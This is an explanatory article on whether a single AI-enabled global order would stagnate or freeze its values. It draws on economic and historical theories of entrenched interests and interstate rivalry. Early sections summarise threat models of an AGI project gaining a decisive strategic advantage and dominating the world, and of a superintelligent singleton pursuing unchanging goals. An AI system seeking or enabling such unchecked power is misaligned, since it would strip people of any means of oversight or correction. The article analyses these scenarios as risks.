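# Stagnation and value ossification under a single AI-enabled global order

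## What a single global order is, and the two ways it could freeze

A single global order is a political arrangement in which one authority, or one enforced set of rules, overrides all others everywhere and faces no outside rival. No such order has ever existed. Some empires claimed the whole world but governed only part of it, and the United Nations includes nearly every country but cannot overrule the powerful ones. Artificial intelligence has made such an order more plausible, because machines that could do the work of soldiers, police, officials and researchers might give one group the means to govern everyone.

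Independent states put pressure on one another through war, trade, emigration, imitation and example. This pressure is called external competition, and it would disappear under a single global order. Invention might then stop, or moral views might stop changing, or both.

### Singletons

The usual technical term for a single global order is *singleton*. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, used it for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. This agency can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and control the major features of its domain, including taxes and territorial allocation. A government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if there were independent space colonies within reach.

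Very different arrangements fit this definition. Bostrom's examples include a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship and a superintelligent machine too powerful for anyone to thwart. His examples also include orders with no ruler. Suppose a moral code requires its followers to treat each other better than they treat everyone else. Once enough people follow it and can check on each other well enough, the holdouts do better by joining, and the code spreads to everyone. If its rules are extensive enough, they then direct world society much as a government would. Bostrom even counted a world in which all advanced cultures come to share the same basic values on their own, though "agency" is a strained word for that.

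Bostrom writes that a singleton "need not be monolithic". It could contain many different people and groups with conflicting goals, as a liberal democracy does, and its inhabitants could elect its leaders. A machine in charge might enforce a few background conditions, such as security, and be almost unnoticeable in daily life. Bostrom warned against picturing every singleton as a giant, rigid, unimaginative human bureaucracy. This matters because much of the case for stagnation comes from the study of human lobbies, officials and rulers, and that part of the case applies only to global orders that resemble human institutions.

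"Single global order" is a slightly looser term than "singleton". An order with no outside rival may still face revolt, secession or civil war, while a singleton can by definition suppress them. This affects how long a freeze could last, since a breakup from inside could end it.

Bostrom introduced the concept because singletons of every kind could solve global coordination problems. A world of independent powers may be unable to stop an arms race or a scramble to use up the resources of space. But if a singleton went bad, there would be no healthier society outside it to overtake it or take in its people. Bostrom thought it more likely than not that a singleton would eventually form.

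### A decisive lead, or a treaty

One way a single global order could form is through a technological breakthrough that puts one group far ahead of everyone else. *AGI and World Government* (2026), a short note from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the arrival of advanced AI, describes how the first project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) could gain such a lead. AGI here means AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a human.

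In this argument, the builders of AGI have to decide what it obeys, assuming they can make it obey anything at all. The obvious answer is a written constitution, with the project's governing board as the final authority on what it means and when to amend it. The board then controls the AGI and, by default, the systems the project builds later. An "intelligence explosion" follows, in which AI speeds up AI research so much that AGI soon leads to superintelligence. This gives the project a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for complete world domination. Forethought's examples include automating more than 99 percent of the economy, disarming every other military power without bloodshed, and stopping anyone else from building superintelligence. The project might give power back, for instance by publishing its models, but that would be its own decision.

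Any of these steps could fail. The outcome depends on how fast AI improves, how long the fast period lasts, and how far the project can get without outside suppliers and partners. Forethought did not claim to know any of these, and described its note as closer to work in progress than its usual publications. A private company seems the least likely to succeed, because its own government starts with far more force and can take it over. If a state leads the project, other states could bargain for a copy of the model by threatening war or withholding the parts needed to make chips. A coalition of states would be harder to resist, especially if it included the whole chip supply chain.

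So far in this contest, the leading country, the United States, is the one using chips as a weapon. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including those that Chinese entities rent in overseas data centres, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, judged China "probably many years behind" in building its own. Bessent is not a neutral source, and a lead in chips falls far short of the power to disarm everyone else.

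The other route is agreement. Bostrom expected support for a singleton to grow if global problems became more pressing, and a catastrophe could speed this up. The League of Nations and the United Nations both grew out of world wars. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) describes treaties that AGI systems would enforce. Two countries would build all their military and police AIs to uphold the treaty, and each would verify that the other had done so. This verification requires a much better understanding of how AI systems work internally than anyone has now. If the strongest states bound themselves this way and made the rest comply, one enforced set of rules would have final authority, without the states merging or forming a world government in the ordinary sense.

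By late 2026 negotiation had not come near this. allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) reports that on 23 November, at a summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on states to "begin discussions" on a common framework for managing AI risks, with shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, and independent oversight of advanced models. Guterres, whose term ends in December, wanted the framework within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The next day he pointed the Security Council to two existing bodies, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). One is a forum in which every country can speak and the other is a scientific panel that gives them all the same evidence, but neither can compel anyone.

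Two weeks earlier France had gathered signatures for the Paris Call, a declaration on the safety of the most advanced models. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments, including France, Britain, Japan and Canada, and nine companies as signatories. President Emmanuel Macron later put the count at 18 heads of state and government. The journalist Ana-Maria Stanciuc reported in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (2026) that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The signatories left the final say on safety standards to individual countries, promising to comply with those that "competent national authorities" establish or recognise. They also stated that no state, company or international organisation could manage all the risks alone.

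Washington and Beijing have made direct agreements on AI, though they expect to remain rivals. At a September summit that otherwise produced no major breakthroughs, they agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents, Huizhong Wu of the Associated Press reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). In November, Bessent said that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, AsiaOne reported.

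How a single order came about would probably affect how it froze. A project that won through a decisive lead would start with one constitution, written by a few people and perhaps in a hurry, so the main danger would be that their values became fixed. A negotiated order would start with many members whose consent it needed, so its rules would be hard to change even when everyone could see that they no longer worked.

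### Stagnation, ossification and lock-in

Stagnation is a lasting fall in the rate at which a society finds and adopts better techniques and institutions. The term refers to the pace of improvement, not the standard of living, so a rich society can stagnate.

Value ossification is a state in which argument, experience and dissent have less and less effect on a society's ruling values, though those values could still change. A value's age alone is not evidence of ossification. A country that has rejected slavery for two centuries has not ossified on this question if its people remain free to argue about slavery and keep finding the case against it convincing. If the country jails anyone who raises the question, it has begun to ossify, even though its view of slavery is correct.

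A society could suffer from either condition without the other, at least on paper. The table gives an imagined global order for each combination.

| | Ruling values still respond to argument and dissent | Ruling values have ossified |
|---|---|---|
| **Techniques keep improving** | A world republic whose regions try out different laws and copy the ones that work | A superintelligent machine that encourages variety among its subjects because variety serves its own unchanging goals |
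| **Techniques stagnate** | A world federation in which old industries block new machines, while voters go on revising its laws on punishment or the treatment of animals | A world dictatorship that suppresses new machines and new doctrines alike, as threats to its rule |

An order that keeps inventing while its values stay fixed is the easiest kind to overlook. The idea comes from Bostrom, who suggested that a superintelligent singleton might use evolutionary algorithms (programs that generate many variants and keep the most successful) to increase diversity inside its domain, if that helped it reach its goals. Such an order could keep producing new medicines and materials for as long as there were any to find, and never reconsider what they were for. The Soviet Union is a partial parallel, since it put the first satellite into orbit in 1957 under a doctrine that its citizens could not openly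 dispute. But it was racing the United States at the time, so it is weak evidence of what an unrivalled power would do.

It is also doubtful that human rulers could sustain fixed values alongside technological progress. New technologies change who is rich, who is armed and who can talk to whom, so a ruler who wants values to stay fixed has reason to fear them. If that fear usually leads rulers to suppress new technology, ossified values bring stagnation. The combination is more plausible where the ruler has nothing to fear from its subjects' inventions.

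Value lock-in is a stronger condition than ossification. It is the point after which powerful actors are very unlikely, for a very long time, to hold values outside a narrow set. This follows a definition by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman in *AGI and Lock-in*, which Forethought, in its essay on path-dependence, calls the best definition it knows of. Because the definition rests on probability, it covers rulers who could change their views at any time but never do, which the essay treats as a central case. A more natural reading of the phrase, a state that nobody is able to leave, would exclude them.

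Under this definition, a locked-in society can still change a great deal. It might swing between boom and bust forever and count as locked in because it never leaves the cycle. Or the United States or China might become the dominant power after the arrival of superintelligence, and its system of government might then change many times, while the long-run result still depended on which of the two had won. So flexible a definition is also vague. As Forethought concedes, no clear line separates lock-in from the ordinary influence of early events on later ones, because nobody has said how large a drop in uncertainty has to be before it counts.

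Ossification can end without leading to lock-in. Soviet doctrine grew more rigid for decades, then gave way within a few years under Mikhail Gorbachev. Lock-in can also happen while public debate is still lively, if the group whose values will prevail has already secured its position and debate can no longer dislodge it. A group may even lock in a procedure for revising its values, so that they keep changing but only in ways the procedure allows. History offers examples of ossification but can hardly offer a clear example of lock-in, because a few centuries of records cannot show what would have lasted for a very long time. Whether AI makes lock-in feasible is therefore more a question about technology than about precedent.

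### Rivals, openness and internal competition

People who argue from history that isolation ruined a country can mean several things by "isolation". The country may have had no serious rivals, meaning independent powers that could conquer it, outgrow it or attract its people. It may have shut out foreign goods and ideas. Or it may have been centralised, with provinces, cities and firms that did not compete with one another.

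Foreign rivalry, foreign exchange and internal competition do not always occur together. The Soviet Union had a powerful rival, kept out most foreign goods and ideas, and allowed little competition among its parts. Tokugawa Japan, which a line of military rulers governed from 1603 to 1868, faced little foreign threat for most of that time and restricted trade tightly, yet more than two hundred lords ran their own domains. The Roman Empire had one great rival on its eastern frontier, bought pepper from India, and contained cities that competed for the emperor's favour. If all three grew more slowly than they might have, the reasons could differ.

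A single global order by definition has no rivals and nothing foreign to admit or keep out. It contains every inventor and tradition on Earth, and its rulers can choose whether to let ideas travel between regions and whether to let its parts compete. The historical evidence on rivals therefore applies to every global order, while the evidence on trade barriers and centralisation applies only to one that chose to restrict ideas or to centralise.

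That evidence is the most incomplete, because no past society lacked rivals altogether. Even Tokugawa Japan admitted Dutch and Chinese merchants at Nagasaki, and American warships arrived in 1853. Historical cases therefore show only the effects of weak rivalry, which can mislead in both directions. They can make a world without rivals look safer than it would be, because distant rivals may have kept rulers more alert. Outsiders also sometimes ended a stagnant period, so nobody knows how long it would have lasted. But societies that shut out foreigners also cut themselves off from most of the world's inventions. A global order need not do that, so blaming all of a closed country's backwardness on its lack of rivals would overstate how much a global order would stagnate.

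## How stable societies accumulate entrenched coalitions

A society with access to every invention may still fail to adopt many of them. The American economist Mancur Olson (1932–1998) blamed the lobbies, cartels, unions and professional associations that build up wherever politics stays stable for long. His theory does not depend on a bad ruler or a closed border, so it applies to almost any global order in which people with incomes to protect still have some say over the rules.

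### Why small groups organise first

Olson (1965) argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* that large groups of people with a common interest will not act on it together, even if all of them are rational and agree on the goal. Social scientists had previously assumed that they would. Suppose wheat farmers would gain from a tariff on imported grain. The tariff would raise the price for every farmer, including those who paid no dues to the farm lobby, and one farmer's dues hardly affect whether it passes. Each farmer therefore does best by leaving the lobbying to the others.

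This problem is worse in larger groups. In a group of *n* equal members, a member who acts alone for the group gets 1/*n* of the benefit. If a campaign costs $1 million and would win an industry $20 million, a firm has reason to pay for it alone if the industry has ten equal firms, but not if it has thirty. Members of small groups can also negotiate who pays, because each notices whether the others do. Olson (2008) pointed out in *collective action*, an entry in a dictionary of economics, that in a group of a million nobody notices whether another member pays.

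Large groups can still organise if they find what Olson called selective incentives, meaning rewards or penalties that depend on whether a person contributes. Unions have made membership a condition of employment. Medical associations offer their members journals, referrals and insurance. The Illinois Farm Bureau sold farmers cheap car insurance and also lobbied, according to the online economics library Econlib. Inventing such incentives usually takes a clever organiser and some luck, so groups form slowly. Britain's first modern trade union dates from 1851, about a century after the Industrial Revolution began.

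Olson's examples of groups that never organise are consumers, taxpayers, the unemployed and the poor. The unemployed cannot make membership a condition of a job, and people who want to enter a closed trade have no benefit to withhold from those who don't join them. So the people who would gain from a new product or an open profession are mostly unorganised, while those who would lose often have an organisation with an office and staff.

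Once a group has found a selective incentive, it has a reason to exist apart from its original purpose. A farmer who joined for the insurance, for example, will stay for it. Olson also cited the sociologist Max Weber's observation that an organisation can outlive its purpose because some official makes a living from it. He added that organisations often perish if they do nothing for their members, but his theory only requires that they form faster than they disappear.

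### The arithmetic of a small share

In *The Rise and Decline of Nations* (1982), Olson wrote that these groups can use their power to make their members richer either by raising the whole society's income or by taking a larger share of existing income. A group that takes a larger share while doing little to raise the total is a distributional coalition.

Suppose a group earns a share *s* of total income, and a law would transfer an amount *G* to it while shrinking total income by *L*. The group bears only *sL* of the loss, so it gains if *sL* is less than *G*, or equivalently if *L* is less than *G*/*s*. A group with 1 percent of total income therefore gains from a $1 billion transfer as long as the transfer costs society less than $100 billion. For a group with a third of total income, the limit is $3 billion.

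A small share of total income also gives a group little reason to promote growth. A group with 1 percent of income that campaigns for better schools or ports pays the full cost of the campaign but receives about 1 percent of the benefit. It gains only if the campaign raises total income by more than a hundred times what it cost.

All the groups together can end up worse off this way. Suppose an economy worth $1,000 billion has 100 equal groups, and each obtains a privilege that brings it $1 billion at the others' expense and destroys $2 billion. The transfers roughly cancel out, leaving a total loss of $200 billion, or $2 billion for each group. Yet a group that gave up its privilege alone would lose $1 billion and get back only $20 million, its share of the $2 billion no longer destroyed. A bargain in which everyone gave up their privileges would avoid these losses, but Olson thought no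 country would ever reach one, because too many of the affected people have nobody to bargain for them.

These figures are upper limits on the damage a selfish group would tolerate. They do not show that real lobbies do anywhere near this much damage, or that governments give lobbies whatever they ask for.

Olson also expected coalitions to slow a society down, in addition to taking from it. The blog post *Distributional coalitions slow down a society’s capacity to adopt new technologies* (2014) lists the nine implications he drew. Coalitions decide more slowly than the people and firms that belong to them, because members have to agree first. They have crowded agendas, keep newcomers out, and prefer to fix prices, which then fail to adjust when conditions change. Their deals with government make the rules longer, so more officials and specialists are needed to interpret them. For example,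 a new machine that one factory owner could have installed in a month now has to wait for a union agreement, a licensing board and a revised safety code, each of which may have a good reason to exist. Olson called the combined effect institutional sclerosis.

The arithmetic also implies that very large groups should behave better, because their stake in total income is large enough to make them care about society as a whole. Olson called this an encompassing interest. His main example was Sweden, where one organisation included nearly all unionised manual workers and the employers' bodies were also broad. Without this explanation, Sweden would count against his theory, because it grew well even though its lobbies had survived the war intact. But *The rise and decline of Mancur Olson's view* (Rosser, 2007) notes that encompassing groups are hard to organise because they are large, and that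 they have a better chance in a small, homogeneous country. A global order would govern a large and diverse population, so it would lack these advantages.

### Rulers who own a share of everything

A single ruler can acquire an encompassing interest without organising anyone. In *Power and Prosperity* (2000), Olson compared governments to bandits. A roving bandit takes everything and moves on, but a stationary bandit, who plans to rob the same people for years, leaves them enough to keep producing and protects them from other thieves.

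Olson and Martin McGuire worked out the economics in *The Economics of Autocracy and Majority Rule* (1996). A ruler who collects half of all income in taxes might consider raising the rate enough to take another $1 from existing income. If the higher rate discourages so much work that total income falls by $2, the ruler loses $1 in revenue, which cancels the gain. Even a selfish ruler then has no reason to raise the rate. This is the earlier inequality with the tax rate in place of *s*. The same ruler will pay for roads and courts as long as each extra dollar spent raises total income by more than $2. A ruling majority has even more reason for restraint, because high taxes also shrink its members' own incomes.

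A secure world ruler would be an extreme case of a stationary bandit, because nobody could invade and there would be nowhere else to rob. This is a good reason to doubt that a global dictatorship would plunder its subjects into poverty, although the same reasoning implies heavy taxation rather than generosity.

A ruler with a stake in the country's total income may still fail to promote growth. One who is dying or expects a coup has little reason to care about next decade's income, and Olson thought that every autocracy would sooner or later produce a ruler who behaved like a roving bandit. Rulers also have to govern through other people, whose shares of that income are small. In Olson's account of the Soviet Union, as Econlib summarises it, managers, officials and workers gradually gained control over the state enterprises that supplied most of the revenue, until by the late 1980s almost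 none of it reached the government. The leadership's stake in total income did not prevent these narrower interests from growing. A ruler may also resist an invention that would enrich the country if it threatens the ruler's own position.

### How larger markets broke the guilds

Olson held that joining small jurisdictions into a large one can undo coalitions. *Integración económica y cambios en la eficiencia y crecimiento económicos* (Olson 1981), an article about European integration, begins with medieval towns. A town had only a few merchants or craftsmen in each trade, and they probably knew one another. Bad roads and local tolls kept out competing goods. These conditions favored guilds, which could fix prices and limit entry through apprenticeship. Some guilds excused masters' sons from apprenticeship.

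In the early modern period, the English and French monarchies and the rebel Dutch provinces joined these markets. They tended to remove local tolls, and they built roads and canals. A guild that had controlled all the cloth in one town now controlled a small part of the cloth in a kingdom and had little influence over the kingdom's government. To get its monopoly back, it would have had to combine with the guilds of many other towns, and large groups organise slowly.

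Merchants meanwhile moved work to the countryside, carrying wool to villagers' homes for spinning and weaving and later collecting the finished cloth. This raised transport costs and gave the villagers a chance to steal. Since the same techniques would have worked in town, Olson took this as a sign that merchants accepted the added expense and risk of theft to escape the guilds. Many of the old towns fell behind. York was England's third-largest city in 1600, with 12,000 people. By 1801 it had grown only to 16,000 and ranked seventeenth, while Manchester, which had not been among the six largest in 1600, was second with 84,000.

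Olson admitted that the timing proved nothing by itself. Manchester, for example, also had coal nearby. He offered the argument mainly as a prompt for research, and he had no measurement of how much economies gain when integration weakens coalitions. The estimates he cited for the European Common Market were tiny. The economist Bela Balassa put its cumulative effect at half a percent of the members' income by 1965. Olson replied that such studies leave out the pressure that a wider market puts on protected firms. This is plausible, but the size of the benefit remains unknown.

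He did not expect the benefit to last. New interest groups formed at the national level, and the trading states of early modern Europe eventually became as restrictive as the guild towns. The United States had accumulated thousands of national lobbies and lost much of the advantage of its huge internal market. He thought the Common Market's main gains were probably temporary too, though Europe's many languages would slow collusion and each new member country would make it a little harder.

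### Early gains, then an open question

A world order that opened its internal borders would be the largest merger of all, and it should at first do good by weakening old lobbies. A steel industry once protected by a national tariff would have to compete with every other steelmaker on Earth. To regain its protection, it would need allies on several continents and the attention of a government with many other concerns. The size of this benefit depends on how the order comes about. A conquering project could abolish national tariffs and licences at once, but a treaty among existing states might keep most of them to win those states' consent, in which case the old lobbies would lose very little.

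Forming a world order would also be the last merger of countries. Olson predicted that coalitions accumulate in stable societies with unchanged boundaries, and a world order's boundaries could change only if it broke up or expanded into space. The Common Market could keep unsettling its cartels by admitting new countries, but a world order would have none left to admit. Olson also believed that foreign armies had cleared away the lobbies in Germany and Japan, and a world order would have no foreign armies to do this.

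Lobbies that did survive would have less reason for restraint. Suppose an industry earns 5 percent of the income of a country that produces a tenth of world output. Within that country, the industry profits from a transfer as long as the loss to the country is less than 20 times the industry's gain. In a single world economy, its share of income is half a percent, so the limit rises to 200 times. The industry would have more incentive to seek harmful policies but less chance of obtaining them, and Olson's theory gives no way to tell which change would matter more. If the industry united with its counterparts everywhere, its share would recover, but so many members would take a long time to organise. An industry that consists of a few giant firms worldwide is the exception, because it could organise as easily as a guild in a small town and would have influence everywhere.

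Leaving more power with regional governments would help meet local needs, but it would also strengthen entrenched coalitions. Olson considered world government in his 1981 article. He wrote that the most inclusive government would always be best if the only concern were problems that cross borders, such as acid rain. But the people of Marseille may want to spend more on fighting crime in their city, and a national vote could refuse them even where the benefits exceed the costs, because most of the voters would pay and get nothing. He therefore wanted governments at several levels. However, guilds did best in small jurisdictions, so regions in a world order would need to keep their markets open to one another.

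Olson's theory does not predict whether lobbies in a new world order would take decades or centuries to form, or whether the damage they do would ever level off. Peaceful reform is also possible. Rosser pointed out that Britain, Olson's chief example of a country held back by old interest groups, began to break their power under Margaret Thatcher just as Olson's book came out, without invasion or revolution. That undercuts any claim that stagnation is inevitable in a stable democracy. But Germany and other countries had been growing faster than Britain for decades, and a single world order would have no such comparison to create pressure for reform.

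### Voting down a new technology

The economists Per Krusell and José-Víctor Ríos-Rull built a mathematical model in which the timing can be calculated. People in the model vote on whether to allow the next technology based on how it would affect their own incomes, and they do not organise into lobbies.

In the 1992 draft by Krusell and Rios-Rull (1992), in *Choosing Not To Grow*, people live for three periods. Someone who spends the first two periods working with one technology can manage it in the third, and everyone else remains an ordinary worker. With *m* managers and *n* workers, a technology of generation *k* produces

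*output = γᵏ · mᵃ · n¹⁻ᵃ*

where *γ* is the improvement from one generation of technology to the next and *a*, between 0 and 1, is the weight of managers in production. Under this formula a manager earns more when there are more workers to manage. If young people go off to learn a newer technology, fewer of them are available to work for today's managers. Managers, and people halfway through training to become managers, therefore tend to favour a ban. The young want the new technology. So do older workers without special skills in an economy that is growing, because every young person who is studying is one competitor fewer.

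Krusell and Ríos-Rull computed an example with three generations of three voters each, in which each technology was 2.2 times as productive as the last. The economy always ended either in permanent growth, with voters approving every new technology five to four, or in permanent stagnation, with voters rejecting every one six to three. Of 28 possible starting mixes of skills, 16 led to stagnation and 12 to growth.

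The votes of the middle-aged mattered most. If all three of them had begun learning the newest technology, they voted to protect that investment. If none had, all three were about to manage an older technology and wanted plenty of workers for it. The economy stagnated in both cases. It grew when exactly one of the three was learning the newest technology, and when two were, the result depended on the skills of the old. Banning new technology for a single period was enough to end growth in the growing economy, but allowing it for a single period did not restore growth in the stagnant one.

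A ban can last forever in this model because it creates its own supporters. While it is in force, the young can train only in the old technology, so by the next vote they have skills to protect. In the published version, *Vested Interests in a Positive Theory of Stagnation and Growth* (Krusell and Ríos-Rull, 1996), the economy instead goes through long cycles of stagnation and growth. Successful innovators become incumbents and have new technologies banned, and innovation returns only as those incumbents leave the economy. So stagnation lasts if new incumbents replace retiring ones fast enough to keep a majority, and otherwise comes in cycles.

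Both versions leave out payments from winners to losers. Growth increases total income, so the winners could in principle pay the losers to accept it, and Krusell and Ríos-Rull warned in the draft that allowing such payments might fundamentally change their predictions. In *Special Interests and Technological Change* (1999), the economists Bellettini and Ottaviano objected to the use of majority voting. They argued that rules about technology usually come from regulators under pressure from interest groups, and that majority voting gives too much weight to the size of each generation. In their model, the young and the old instead bid for a regulator's favour. This too can produce cycles of stagnation and change, depending on how much workers gain from practice with an old technology and how much better the new one is. The bidding is efficient for the people alive at the time, but generally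 not for later generations, who cannot bid.

*For Sale* (Bridgman, Livshits and MacGee, 2004) came closer to Olson. Its model has many industries, and the skilled workers in each can pay the government to ban better technology. Workers outside the industry would gain from stopping them but cannot make one another contribute. In some cases the bans come and go. Young workers crowd into the few industries without a ban, and so many learn the same skill that it earns nothing extra. In the next period, nobody finds a ban worth buying. Over the long run, bans make the country poorer but do not reduce its average growth rate.

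That last result depends on better technology continuing to arrive from outside the small country in the model. It arrives whether or not the country uses it, so an industry can catch up as soon as its ban ends. A global order would have to make its own advances. The 1992 draft is the better guide to that case, because in it each technology must be adopted before the next can follow, so a ban stops progress altogether. Bridgman and colleagues also found that bans become more common when each new technology is a smaller improvement, since the government then gives up less by granting them. Under a global order, a slowdown in invention could therefore lead to more bans, which would slow invention further.

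A government that blocks a new technology to protect an industry must also block imports, because foreign firms that are free to use the technology would otherwise undersell that industry. Under a single global order there would be no foreign firms, so a worldwide ban would hold without trade barriers.

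## How rival states keep rulers from blocking change

Foreign firms are one of several outside pressures on a country that refuses better techniques. Bostrom listed five things that can happen when a state stagnates or adopts a ruinous economic system. Other states may overtake it, or they may invade or intervene. Some of its people may emigrate. Technology and science from abroad may gradually reach it. And more successful societies may inspire its people to demand reform or start a revolution. None of this could happen to a singleton, because each requires a society outside it.

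These safeguards often fail. North Korea fell behind South Korea decades ago and tens of thousands of its people have fled, yet the same family still rules it. But rivals can influence a government even without an invasion or an exodus, because a ruler who foresees one may allow changes to avoid it. Losing rivals could therefore matter even if invasions and revolutions were already rare.

### Hume and Kant on rival states

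The philosopher David Hume made an early version of this argument in a 1742 essay, part of which the economics blog Marginal Revolution reprinted in *Hume on the Rise And Progress of the Arts And Sciences* (2022). Hume thought that small neighbouring states were good for learning because they limited the spread of authority, including the authority of famous thinkers. He believed a great reputation could discourage independent thought as much as a king could. Neighbours who trade but are jealous of each other examine each other's ideas more critically, so an idea that becomes popular in one country often fails in the next. Hume described China as one vast empire where nobody dared to resist prevailing opinion. If he was right, a global order might become intellectually uniform even without censorship.

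Hume had little evidence about China, however. *'One vast empire'* (Dodds, 2018) describes the Scottish Enlightenment's references to the country as few and fragmentary. Hume also considered whether China's long-lasting system of government could be an example for the West. He had better evidence about Europe. His *Of the Jealousy of Trade* argues that rivalry among nations keeps industry alive in all of them. The only trading state that should fear its neighbours' progress was one like the Dutch Republic, which lived by carrying and brokering other countries' goods.

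Immanuel Kant argued in 1784 that even selfish rulers would grant their subjects freedom. Restrictions on liberty damage trade, and a state with less trade has less power over its neighbours, so a ruler who wants to expand has to loosen the restrictions. A ruler with no neighbours would not have this reason to loosen them.

Kant returned to the subject in 1795 in the *First Supplement of the Guarantee for Perpetual Peace*, where he preferred separate states, even with the constant danger of war, to a single universal monarchy. "Laws always lose in vigor what government gains in extent", he wrote, so a world monarchy would become a soulless despotism, stifle the seeds of good, and then fall into anarchy. His prediction of collapse depended on the difficulty of governing distant places, which was severe when orders travelled by horse. A government that could watch and act everywhere at once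 might remain despotic without collapsing.

The economic historian Joel Mokyr later gave a more detailed account in *Mobility, Creativity, and Technological Development* (2005). He argued that Europe's division protected new ideas in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries because its rulers could not agree on whom to silence. No European society of the time was unusually tolerant. Pope Paul IV, for example, alienated the Habsburgs, the main Catholic power, and denounced the leader of the Catholic reaction in England as a heretic. Printers could publish a banned book in another country and smuggle it back. Scholars all over Europe also read one another, so a thinker could reach a much larger audience than any one ruler's territory could provide.

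Mokyr adopted the historian Jean Baechler's idea that an intermediate degree of political division works best. An inventor on a small, isolated island has too few customers to make the effort worthwhile, while a single empire has too little competition. A single global order would give every thinker the largest possible audience but put all of it under one authority.

Europe's division also did harm. The religious wars in France and Germany were ruinous, and rulers used trade policy to enrich their friends. Mokyr rejected the popular theory that European states became rich because competition for taxpayers kept taxes low. Britain had one of the most successful economies and was one of the most heavily taxed countries, and it spent most of the revenue on war.

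### Cardwell's law

Donald Cardwell, a British historian of technology, observed that no nation has stayed technologically creative for long. Mokyr named this Cardwell's law and explained it in *Creative Forces* (1993), an essay for the magazine Reason. Success creates people who want to keep things as they are, and sooner or later they gain enough influence over laws and institutions to slow or stop innovation. The Dutch led the world in the seventeenth century and the British in the early nineteenth, but both later became followers. Mokyr compared the process to a relay race, with each society carrying the torch for a while before passing it on.

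Mokyr (1996) argues in *Innovation and Its Enemies* that people who expect to lose from a new technique try to move the decision about it from the market to a legislature, a court or a licensing agency, because refusing to buy it does not stop anyone else from doing so. Factory owners rarely do this, because they can buy the new machines themselves. Skilled workers do it more often, because a person who has spent decades learning one trade cannot easily learn another. If the opponents of change become powerful enough, they can also make schools teach respect for tradition, and then they no longer need to fight each invention separately.

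Olson's coalitions are one form of this resistance. Mokyr went further, concluding that a world with one government and one set of laws, "no matter how benevolent and enlightened", would eventually stop progressing, because no other state could take over when its creativity ran out.

A year later, Mokyr (1994) put the argument in mathematical form in *Cardwell's Law and the political economy of technological progress*. He simulated the struggle between innovators and their opponents with urn models, which represent chance events as draws of balls from an urn whose contents can change between draws. He found that under fairly general conditions a single economy eventually stagnates and cannot recover. A world of several competing economies does not stagnate, even if each of them would have done so alone.

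In the long run, having many countries protects against global stagnation mainly if rivals can revive a country that has stopped innovating. If each of ten countries has a 1 percent chance every year of falling into permanent stagnation, the chance that all ten have stagnated is only about 1 percent after a century, but 94 percent after five centuries. The result changes if a stagnant country has a 5 percent chance every year of recovering, as long as at least one other country is still innovating. Each country then spends about a sixth of its time in stagnation, and the chance that all ten are stagnant at once is roughly one in 60 million.

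The calculation assumes that countries stagnate and recover independently. If they adopted the same laws, one powerful lobby could stop progress in all of them. Mokyr worried this could happen in the European Community, the forerunner of the European Union, although he thought competition with North America and the Pacific might make up for it. His ideal was a few large, open blocs that competed peacefully. He admitted that this would be hard to maintain, since the rivalry that produced many inventions in Europe after 1850 ended in the First World War.

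Cardwell's observation has weaknesses as a law of history. A country can lose its lead because others catch up, without becoming less creative. Mokyr also reported in 1993 that many people thought the United States was about to succumb to it, but in the three decades since, American companies have led the world in internet services and artificial intelligence. A defender of the law could reply that the United States had rivals and so was never left to itself, but a defender could say the same of any country that stays creative.

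### Leaving as a check on government

The English historian Edward Gibbon pointed out that a tyrant's victim in the Europe of his day could easily find safety and a new career in another country, while a Roman emperor's subjects could not, because their empire "filled the world". Thomas Hobbes and Hugo Grotius both fled to Paris in the seventeenth century, and René Descartes spent many years in the Netherlands.

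The legal scholar Ilya Somin has developed this into a general case against world government. Writing for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, he compares voting in elections with "voting with your feet". A single voter has almost no chance of changing an election result, so most voters have little reason to learn about policy. Someone who moves to another country gets a different government, so they have good reason to learn which one is better. Governments that want workers and investment must also compete for them. Under a world government, people could not leave or threaten to leave, because there would be no other government to move to.

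Existing borders weaken this argument, because most people who would like to move to a richer or freer country cannot get permission. Somin concedes that a world government might remove those barriers and let people choose among regions. That would make it easier to escape a bad regional government, but people still could not escape the central one, and Somin notes that many governments restrict movement even within their own borders. Emigration can also help a bad ruler by removing the people most likely to rebel.

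Citizens of a democratic world government could vote out bad leaders, but the government might not stay democratic. Somin considers one with a 1 percent chance each year of becoming a dictatorship. He puts the risk over a century at 37 percent, but that is the chance that democracy survives, and the risk is actually 63 percent. If democracy does fall, no free country remains to shelter the dictatorship's opponents.

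### Why a ruler might refuse to get richer

The resistance Mokyr describes comes mainly from people who would lose income. In *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective* (2002), the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson thought people who would lose power were the greater danger. A group that is sure of keeping power can tax the gains from a new technology and repay itself for any losses. British landowners let industry grow even though it lowered the value of their land. A group that expects to lose power cannot later force anyone to compensate it. Acemoglu and Robinson call this fear of losing power the political replacement effect.

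They suggest several reasons why innovation might weaken a ruler:

- It can enrich a rival group, as industry enriched factory owners in the nineteenth century.
- It can create unrest in unexpected places. A ruler who knows which provinces are rebellious can send all the troops there, but after a great economic change the danger could be anywhere.
- It can change the conditions that the ruler was good at handling. Rulers who have survived for a long time are probably well suited to the world as it is.

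In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, the economy produces output *A*, and the ruler taxes a share of it. An innovation that costs nothing would raise output to *αA*, where *α* is greater than 1. The ruler either adopts it or blocks it. Citizens then learn the cost of replacing the ruler and decide whether to do it. A new ruler always adopts the innovation, because the citizens have already made their choice for that period.

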